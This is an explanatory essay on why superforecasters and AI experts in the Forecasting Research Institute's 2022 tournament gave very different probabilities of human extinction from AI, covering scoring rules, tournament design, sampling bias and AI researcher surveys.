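# Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI

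## Superforecasters, experts and the problem of forecasting extinction

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 169 people to estimate the chances of various disasters for humanity, including extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, meaning a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, put it at 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure. The Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives both estimates.

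The disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction drew attention because of who was on each side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) credits both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge". AI experts know how the systems work and where the research is heading. Superforecasters usually know less about AI, but they have shown on many questions with checkable answers that events they give a 10% chance happen roughly one time in ten. It isn't obvious which group is better placed to judge whether AI will kill everyone.

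The answer also matters outside forecasting. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and the Institute's research director, pointed out that legislators who debate these risks already assume some probability but rarely state it. He granted that both groups might be wrong. But someone who thinks so can at least say whether the estimates are too high or too low, and why.

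### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast is a number from 0% to 100% attached to a claim that will turn out true or false. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on many different days, people can check those forecasts by counting how often it rained. They can't do this with "it might rain tomorrow", because that is consistent with any weather.

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If it rained on 9 of the last 30 days, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for rain today, which a forecaster can then adjust after looking at the clouds. Human extinction has a base rate of zero, but this is little reassurance, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. Forecasters therefore use looser comparisons, such as other species or earlier technologies, and their estimates depend heavily on which comparison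 they choose.

A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event, assuming another happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give a hypothetical example in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, in which forecasters think there is a 50% chance that AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030. They see a 45% chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 if AI reaches that level, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Averaging the two gives an overall forecast of 27.5%, but the gap between them is more interesting because it shows how much the forecasters think AI progress matters for growth.

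The median of a group is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%, the median is 0.4%, while the average is about 7%. One very high answer can raise the average a lot while barely changing the median, so a median expert forecast of 3% is compatible with some experts being very worried.

To find out who is good at this, tournaments mostly use the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number f between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then (f − o)², in the version that Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give, and lower is better. Take the 80% forecast of rain:

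- It rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- It stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who shrugs and says 50% every day gets 0.25 every day. (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use a version that doubles all these numbers, so that the shrug scores 0.5. Scores from different papers are only comparable after checking the scale.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. If she reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she reports 100% to sound bold or 60% to sound careful, her expected score is 0.20. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting her true belief. Researchers call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

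### Where superforecasters come from

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2022 paper, began in the 1980s to ask 284 people who made their living commenting on politics and economics for probabilities of future events, which he later checked against what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

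Tetlock sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on lots of small ones, and found that the foxes forecast more accurately. Hedgehogs lost accuracy fastest on five-year forecasts in their own specialities. According to Karger and colleagues, Tetlock attributed this to slow feedback. This history makes forecasting researchers wary of experts in general, but the finding is about political commentators and would be a weak basis for dismissing a machine-learning researcher's views on machine learning.

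The superforecasters came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions like those intelligence analysts get, such as whether a government would fall before a certain date. Tetlock and his colleagues entered a team called the Good Judgment Project and recruited thousands of volunteers online. At the end of each year, they ranked the volunteers by accuracy, named roughly the top 2% superforecasters and had them work together in teams.

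Superforecasters might just have been lucky, in the way that somebody will get ten heads in a row if thousands of people flip coins. If so, they should have fallen back to average the following year. Some did, but Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next, far more than would be expected by chance.

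Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 test on 200 questions in which the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.096 and the median forecasts of the general public scored 0.121 (lower is better). Someone who always put 69% on whatever ended up happening would score 0.096, and someone who always put 65% on it would score about 0.12. The superforecasters had a real but fairly modest advantage over a crowd of ordinary people whose individual errors cancel out. Karger was similarly restrained in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, where he summarized the Good Judgment Project as showing that ordinary people could match experts, and maybe beat them, in some domains.

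Superforecasters' track record also comes mostly from questions that resolve within about two years. The Institute noted in its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over a period nearly as long as the one to 2100.

### Who counts as a domain expert

The Forecasting Research Institute identified the experts through applications rather than a comparable contest. It had two independent analysts sort applicants by their publications and work history, with a third person to settle disagreements. A domain expert in this research is therefore someone recruited for knowledge of a particular risk, who may never have made a scored forecast. The label also depends on the question, so a specialist in nuclear weapons is a domain expert on nuclear war but an outsider on AI. The 3% comes from the AI experts alone.

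In March 2022, a few months before the tournament began, Karger and colleagues recorded how they expected superforecasters and specialists to perform. They thought superforecasters would predict more accurately. They suspected that specialists would be better at naming early events worth watching, but would also raise more false alarms about events that fitted their theories and be slower to notice when events departed from those theories. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat teams of one kind. They made these predictions before seeing any results, but Tetlock, a co-author, had already spent a decade on superforecasters, so the predictions weren't neutral.

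### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

These three terms sound alike, and a probability for one of them is no use as a probability for another.

The 2022 tournament's question about AI counted any fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction, even if some people survived.

That tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. With eight billion people alive, an event at that threshold would kill 800 million, more than ten times the toll of the Second World War, and leave more than seven billion survivors.

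An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive. That definition is hard to turn into a forecasting question. The Institute's 2023 follow-up study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, instead used extinction or a collapse of population or economy that lasts at least a million years.

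A plague that killed a billion people in two years, after which the world rebuilt within a century, would be only a catastrophe. If AI systems took over, most people died, and a few million lived on in poverty for the rest of time, that would also be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction. Someone can consistently think that a catastrophe like the plague is fairly likely and that extinction is close to impossible, and the gap between two groups may shrink or grow depending on whether they had to forecast catastrophe, existential catastrophe or extinction.

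### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 are difficult to check using Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. Nobody will be left to calculate the scores if humans go extinct, and if humans survive, the forecasts can't be scored until 2100, when many of the forecasters will be dead.

Even then, the answer would settle very little. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that survival in one timeline is poor evidence for either median, because both groups thought survival was by far the most likely outcome. If humanity survives to 2100, the 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast gets 0.00001. Someone who initially thought the true chance was equally likely to be 3% or 0.38% should then raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 50.7%.

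Researchers can test forecasts of ordinary rare events by collecting many of them. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand events a 3% chance, about 30 should happen, compared with about four if the forecaster gives each a 0.38% chance. Researchers can't test forecasts of human extinction this way because there is only one Earth to observe.

Small probabilities are also hard to judge and to score. Karger and colleagues cite a long-standing finding that people give too much weight to a tiny chance once a question has drawn their attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, they score 0.980 and 0.998, although the first person's probability was ten times higher. The paper therefore recommends a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of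 the probability that a person gave to what actually happened, on which higher is better. In the same example, the scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and anybody who had said 0% would get minus infinity, which later scores can't offset. This makes people more careful with small probabilities on questions that resolve, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to resolve the extinction question.

Some scholars would penalise forecasters more for underestimating an extinction risk than for overestimating it, because underestimating seems a much worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock opposed this. They wanted forecasters to report what they really believe, and policymakers to decide afterwards how much caution a given probability calls for. I think they were right, at least for interpreting the forecasts, because readers couldn't tell what a forecaster believed from a 3% that had been padded for safety.

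### What the 2022 paper proposed instead

The paper proposes reciprocal scoring, a method that scores people on how well they predict what other careful forecasters think. An organiser randomly splits highly accurate forecasters into two teams. Each team forecasts, for example, the probability of a pandemic within 25 years, and also predicts the other team's median forecast. The teams learn within days how close their predictions were. Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is called intersubjective accuracy.

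Predicting another team's forecast can lead to the truth. If the other team consists of careful people who are trying to be right, and you know nothing about their particular quirks, then your best guess about their answer is your best guess about the right answer, so the way to win is to work hard on the question. The argument holds only if both conditions are met and the teams don't collude or settle on the same easy number without doing the work.

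In a 2021 experiment that Karger and colleagues cite, asking forecasters to predict each other's answers often gave predictions as accurate as asking them about reality. But those questions had answers that could be checked, and we don't know whether the result holds for forecasts about 2100. Karger and colleagues call intersubjective accuracy a "silver standard" and warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. If all careful forecasters have the same blind spot about AI, they will predict one another accurately despite it. Someone who has learned that superforecasters tend to give low answers can also score well by predicting low answers, whatever the actual risk.

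For this reason the paper also proposes measuring ordinary accuracy. Organisers would ask about early events that resolve within a few years and should be connected with the long-run risk, and see who forecasts them correctly. Choosing those events is the hard part, so the paper suggests a measure called the Evidence Ratio. It is the difference between the average forecast of the final outcome if the early event happens and the average if it doesn't, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each case. In the software-engineering example, the averages are 45% and 10%. If the forecasts in each case have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, the ratio is 35 divided by 10, or 3.5. The paper's example of a useless question is whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. Forecasters give the same chance of rapid economic growth either way, so the ratio is zero.

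This helps only if people who are right about 2025 are also more likely to be right about 2100. The authors expected accuracy to decline over longer horizons, and said no one knew how quickly the links between early and later events would weaken.

The remaining reward is for explanations, but persuading people earns nothing unless it makes their forecasts more accurate. Suppose a reader gives an event 30%, reads your argument and moves to 50%. If the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and you gain 0.24. If it doesn't, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and you lose 0.16. A persuasive speaker with a wrong theory would therefore do badly. Arguments about extinction can't be scored this way until the outcome is known, so for now they can be tested only on nearer-term questions.

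The tournament that opened that June used a version of the scheme. It paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute described these two skills as possible early signs of reliable long-range forecasting, an idea it was still testing.

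## The 2022 tournament and its results on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute named its 2022 contest the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord had recently published his estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and many people were citing them, although they were one philosopher's judgments, mostly about fields outside his own. After COVID-19, some people also claimed to have seen a pandemic coming. Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what large numbers of experts thought about such risks and couldn't find one.

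The estimates they did find used very different definitions of AI risk. Some authors meant human extinction, and others meant that AI would have some bad effect. The team spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long, so that people who disagreed would at least be disagreeing about the same event.

### Who took part

Tetlock's team advertised the tournament in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promising to put superforecasters on teams with specialists in AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. They also wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied.

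Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the Institute's own posts swap these numbers, including its post with Rose Hadshar on the AI results. But the table in that post lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had entered.

The 80 experts included specialists in each of the four fields and a group who study existential risk in general. The organisers took more AI specialists than climate specialists because they had written more questions about AI. Even so, each of the AI experts' medians is based on only about 30 people, and Karger recalled having about ten nuclear experts. He called the experts a convenience sample, meaning that they took part because they were available and willing rather than being drawn at random from their professions.

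### Four stages of forecasting

The tournament ran online, and participants gave both a number and their reasons at every stage:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. The organisers put people on teams with others of their own kind. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
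3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, where superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

Every participant had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, most of them for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress, and a few people answered all 45. Karger estimated that the work took each person about 50 hours. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered spending around 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics. Participants had written more than five million words by the time the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

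### What earned money

The organisers reserved part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule, on questions that would resolve soon.

This doesn't work for questions about 2100, since hardly anybody will try harder today for ten dollars in 78 years. On the long-run questions, the organisers therefore asked participants for their own estimate and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the two predictions counted towards a reward. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", but Karger clarified in the interview that the estimates the Institute mainly reports, including the 3% and the 0.38%, are people's own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly.

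Karger had some reason to think that paying people to predict others' forecasts would make them try harder. When he and his colleagues tested this on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people who simply answered. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI researchers' own estimates for 2100 improve when they also have to guess someone else's.

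The organisers also paid for arguments. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

### The forecasts for AI

These are the final medians Hadshar reports. "AI experts" are the domain experts on AI, of whom 30 answered the question about catastrophe and 29 answered the one about extinction.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
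|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The size of the disagreement depends on whether one looks at the ratio between the estimates or the difference. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but both are small, at one in 5,000 and one in a million. For extinction by 2100, the ratio is only about eight, but the difference is 2.6 percentage points. Karger thought that either measure could be the right one, depending on the use. In a cost-benefit calculation, the expected damage is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage it would do, so an eightfold disagreement about the probability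 becomes an eightfold disagreement about how much to spend. Someone who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%, however, needs to know that the superforecasters already put it at 2% and the experts at 12%.

The superforecasters also place the danger later than the experts do. Over 90% of the extinction risk they forecast falls after 2050, compared with a little over 60% for the experts. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% for the century therefore sees almost no chance of extinction in the next few decades.

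The experts' estimates weren't unusual for the time. Hadshar lists earlier estimates that put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% (a survey by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom) and 1.9% (Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts). The superforecasters were at the low end of published estimates, though the lowest was James Fodor's, at 0.0005% by 2120.

### AI beside the other risks

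The next table compares the two groups' forecasts for several risks by 2100. "Experts" means all the experts in the rows that cover risk from any cause, and specialists on the specific risk in the other rows.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
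| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from asteroids and other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 0 | 0.9 |

(At one point in the interview Karger gives 6% and 1% as the AI figures. That was a slip, since they are the totals for extinction from any cause.)

In percentage points, the groups were much further apart on AI than on any other single risk in the table. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' was larger for AI extinction than for extinction in general, but hardly larger than for nuclear war, where it was also more than seven. Whatever made the superforecasters so much less worried than the AI researchers seems to have affected their forecasts about nuclear war as well.

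Superforecasters and specialists gave almost identical estimates of the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, where millions of years of impacts provide a base rate. They disagreed about risks with no such record, where they had to choose their own comparisons. Before the tournament, Karger had thought that specialists might turn out to be more worried about everything, perhaps because they are bad at handling small probabilities, but the agreement on natural causes doesn't fit that explanation.

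Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in total extinction risk. A reader who commented on the Institute's announcement noted that the 95% confidence intervals around those medians were narrow, with the upper end about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for domain experts. Intervals that narrow around 1% and 6% would not overlap. They describe how precisely the tournament measured each group's median, not how confident individual participants were in their own estimates.

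The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The Institute asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that public discussion might spread dangerous ideas. In that survey, the superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1.8%, nearly as high as for AI, but the chance of biological extinction at only 0.012%. They thought a war or plague might kill a billion people but expected it to leave survivors, and they considered AI the most likely cause of extinction.

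The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and the Institute asked about the total separately. Still, the difference suggests that the superforecasters gave some probability to unlisted causes, or that people answer broad questions less strictly than narrow ones.

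People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger saw more than one possible explanation. Participants may have had a general sense of the world as fragile or resilient that affected all their answers, and some may simply be gloomy people. The risks may also be connected, since someone who expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build should raise both estimates. He didn't think the data could show whether the pattern came from links between the risks or from participants' temperaments.

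Participants disagreed much less on shorter-run questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their answers to the 45 shorter-run questions were surprisingly similar. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* now reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, but the similarity of the two groups' answers limits how much can be learned from the shorter-run questions about who is right.

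### Where both groups would spend more

Surveys before and after the tournament asked participants to divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of those risks. Experts gave AI the largest share every time. Superforecasters did too, except that after the tournament they gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

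This seems at odds with the superforecasters' forecast that nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk was underfunded compared with nuclear risk. The answers fit this, because the first two questions are about where a little more would help, and only the $50 billion question starts from zero. The superforecasters may also have cared more about extinction than catastrophe, and they ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The two groups disagreed little about where the next researcher should go, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold.

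### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

The tournament allows a rough check of whether the whole gap comes from timing. If it does, experts think powerful AI is coming soon and superforecasters think it is far off, but both would be equally frightened if it arrived.

The groups differed on timing, though not hugely. The experts' median forecast for when an AI system would have a long list of advanced abilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their forecasts for when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers with little human help were 2038 and 2050. They disagreed much more about AI's effect on the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

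The survey after the tournament then asked for conditional forecasts. It used two assumptions about what happens by 2070. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI that could replace human labour entirely, or that changed the world about as much. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output rose to more than 115% of its previous record. Hadshar gives the median chances of human extinction:

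| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI as the cause) | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the main results because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts (the number varies by row) who answered the later survey.

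Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed either kind of advanced AI by 2070. Experts raised theirs by a smaller factor, so the ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six under AGI and to three under transformative AI. If the groups disagreed only about when advanced AI will arrive, the ratio would have fallen to one. The gap in percentage points didn't shrink under either assumption, and under AGI it grew from 1.8 points to 5.

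The experts thought extreme economic growth was about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did, but thought extinction was only three times as likely once such growth had happened. Much of their disagreement about extinction may therefore come from disagreement about whether AI will transform the economy at all. This is only suggestive, since the growth question ran to 2100 instead of 2070 and there were only 23 experts. The later survey also didn't define "extinction" or require that AI be the cause.

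The superforecasters' answers are also somewhat hard to reconcile. A person's overall estimate can't be lower than the chance she gives to AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of AI causing extinction if AGI arrives. If one person had given both of the superforecasters' medians, 0.225% overall and 1% with AGI, and attributed all of that 1% to AI, she could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. Yet the median superforecaster expected an AI system with the long list of advanced abilities by 2060. Perhaps the superforecasters expected a long delay between that system and one that could replace all human labour, or perhaps they answered the questions at different times without checking one against another.

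### People who predicted others well

Participants also predicted other people's forecasts. Within both groups, those who did this more accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction.

Hadshar reports medians for the fifth of each group that scored best on understanding what other people thought. The 16 superforecasters in that top fifth put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The top five AI experts put it at 0.24%, which is below the overall superforecaster median and less than a tenth of the 3% for AI experts as a whole. The same five experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the overall expert figure and slightly above the superforecasters' 2.13%.

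If skill at predicting other people reflects good judgment in general, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But five people is very few. Superforecasters also scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts, so they may have known one another's habits without knowing more about AI.

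The scoring alone could also have produced the pattern. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Someone who makes this assumption and puts the chance of extinction at 30% will guess far too high for both groups, while someone who puts it at 0.3% will guess the superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly. The second person would score as the better judge of others' views even if neither had tried to imagine them. The later journal article on the tournament found that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts, which is consistent with this explanation.

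### Why the debate moved so few people

Astral Codex Ten summarised the plan as bringing together the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill and letting the two groups converge on good predictions. In the private forecasts at the first stage, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. After four months, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%.

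That cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The experts' estimate went from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times, which Karger rounded to "a 10x difference to a 10x difference". The superforecasters also lowered their estimate slightly, so the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more.

Even the fall in the experts' median is hard to interpret. A standard statistical test gives less than a 5% chance of seeing so much convergence by luck, but the test assumes that every forecast is independent, and these people had been reading each other's arguments for months. According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. If the most worried experts were also the busiest, and so more likely to drop out, the median could have fallen without anybody changing their mind. Karger accepted that the dropouts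 were a serious problem for measuring changes of opinion. He was less worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed hadn't changed their forecasts much and he guessed that those who left wouldn't have either.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw participants change their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. He also saw an expert base a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, after which the two kept repeating their arguments. He compared the worst exchanges to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

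Some participants blamed the format. One, whose team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of his reasoning by the time it arrived. Another doubted that he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. Karger came to think that the Institute should have asked fewer questions and given the arguments more structure. These complaints are plausible, but the Institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, so a lack of effort can't be the whole explanation.

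*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes two puzzles about the failure to converge. The practical puzzle is why each group changed its view so little on learning that the other held a very different view of AI extinction. The scientific puzzle is why rational people who were offered money for persuading each other still disagreed after months of debate. In theory, each group should treat the other's estimate as evidence, just as a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should become less sure when an equally good doctor disagrees. Each group seems to have decided that the other's judgment was less reliable than its own, at least on this question.

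The report went through public review, including The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), before an 18-page version appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* the next year. In that version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argued that the lack of convergence would be strange if participants had carefully weighed every clue, but less strange if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Forecasters risk less embarrassment by doing this on distant questions, because nobody will be around to confront them if they are wrong about 2100.

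The article's evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could soon be proved wrong. That fits the explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that AI progress is exponential. An exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, as Karger pointed out in the interview, so people who disagree completely about 2100 could sincerely agree about 2024. The evidence also concerns the people most worried about AI, but the superforecasters were just as safe from being proved wrong about 2100. They had even less reason to reconsider after four months of hearing that their estimates were too low, since the people arguing with them had no more data than they did.

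## Was the gap produced by who was asked and how?

After the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, readers soon proposed explanations for the gap that had little to do with AI. The experts may have come from a social circle that worries about AI, or may not have been the right experts. The superforecasters may not have known the arguments, and may have learned too little about them from a shallow debate. Or perhaps nobody can put a sensible number on something so unlikely. If these explanations account for the whole gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, the two groups disagree about AI much less than they seem to.

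### Experts from one movement

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

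The Institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so it was likely to find experts who already took the danger seriously. One reader speculated that personality also biased the sample. Tournaments are a normal activity for superforecasters, but an AI researcher who spends 50 hours on one is doing something unusual, and may also be unusually open to strange-sounding arguments about extinction.

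Meetup attendance doesn't show that anyone's forecast is wrong. Some people worry about AI because their friends do, while others study AI, become worried and then look for people who share the worry.

To estimate roughly how much the attendees could have moved the experts' median, suppose that 12 of the 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question had been to a meetup, and that these were the 12 most worried. (Twelve is a guess, because the 42% covers all 80 experts, including those on climate and nuclear war.) Without them, the median would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers instead of the fifteenth. It could fall a lot if the lower answers were spread widely, or only a little if many were near 3%. This is the worst case, since some attendees probably gave low estimates.

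The Unjournal's evaluators wanted the tournament report to include more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the journal article with the original report. The model's output indicated that the article hadn't followed this suggestion, though The Unjournal acknowledged that this might be wrong. More statistics would help show how uncertain the medians are, but the 30 recruited volunteers would still not be a random sample of AI researchers.

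### What thousands of AI researchers answered

A better check is to survey AI researchers in general, which the research group AI Impacts has done four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) looked up everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

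Three of their questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three differed in the cause and the deadline, and each respondent saw only one. A fourth question asked people to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided a total probability of 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

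| Cause in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machines that outperform humans at every task (worst of five outcomes) | none | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

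The second row is a reason not to treat these numbers as precise. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median for losing control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the same thing had happened in 2022. Naming a specific danger may make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

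AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the question in the first row had risen to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%.

The mean rose by only about two percentage points, even though the median doubled. People who estimate risks like this tend to pick round numbers, such as 5% or 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three versions of the question, so the median only just reached 10%. The year before, the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version.

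### Why the surveys and the tournament aren't directly comparable

The survey questions covered a much broader event than the tournament's did, so the surveys' 5% and the tournament's 3% don't show that the tournament's experts were less worried than their profession. The question put to researchers would count a permanent AI takeover that left eight billion people alive but powerless. The tournament's extinction question wouldn't, because it required a population below 5,000 by 2100. Most of the survey questions also had no deadline.

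The tournament's participants could also discuss and revise their forecasts for months, whereas the researchers answered a long questionnaire once. The fairest comparison is therefore with the AI experts' median of 6% from the tournament's first stage, before any discussion. AI Impacts got 5% for its broader event in 2022, the year of the tournament, although only 149 people answered that version. The tournament's AI experts probably did start out more worried than AI researchers in general, since they gave about the same number to a narrower event, but the difference in wording makes it hard to tell how much more.

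The surveys may also have a selection problem, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace and her co-authors tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitation and offering $50 to complete it. They also checked for bias in who replied and found none large enough to change the results much. But these checks can't rule out a larger bias when 85% of the people invited don't answer. For example, if half of those who reply put the risk at 5% or more, and such people are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, then only a third of the profession holds that view.

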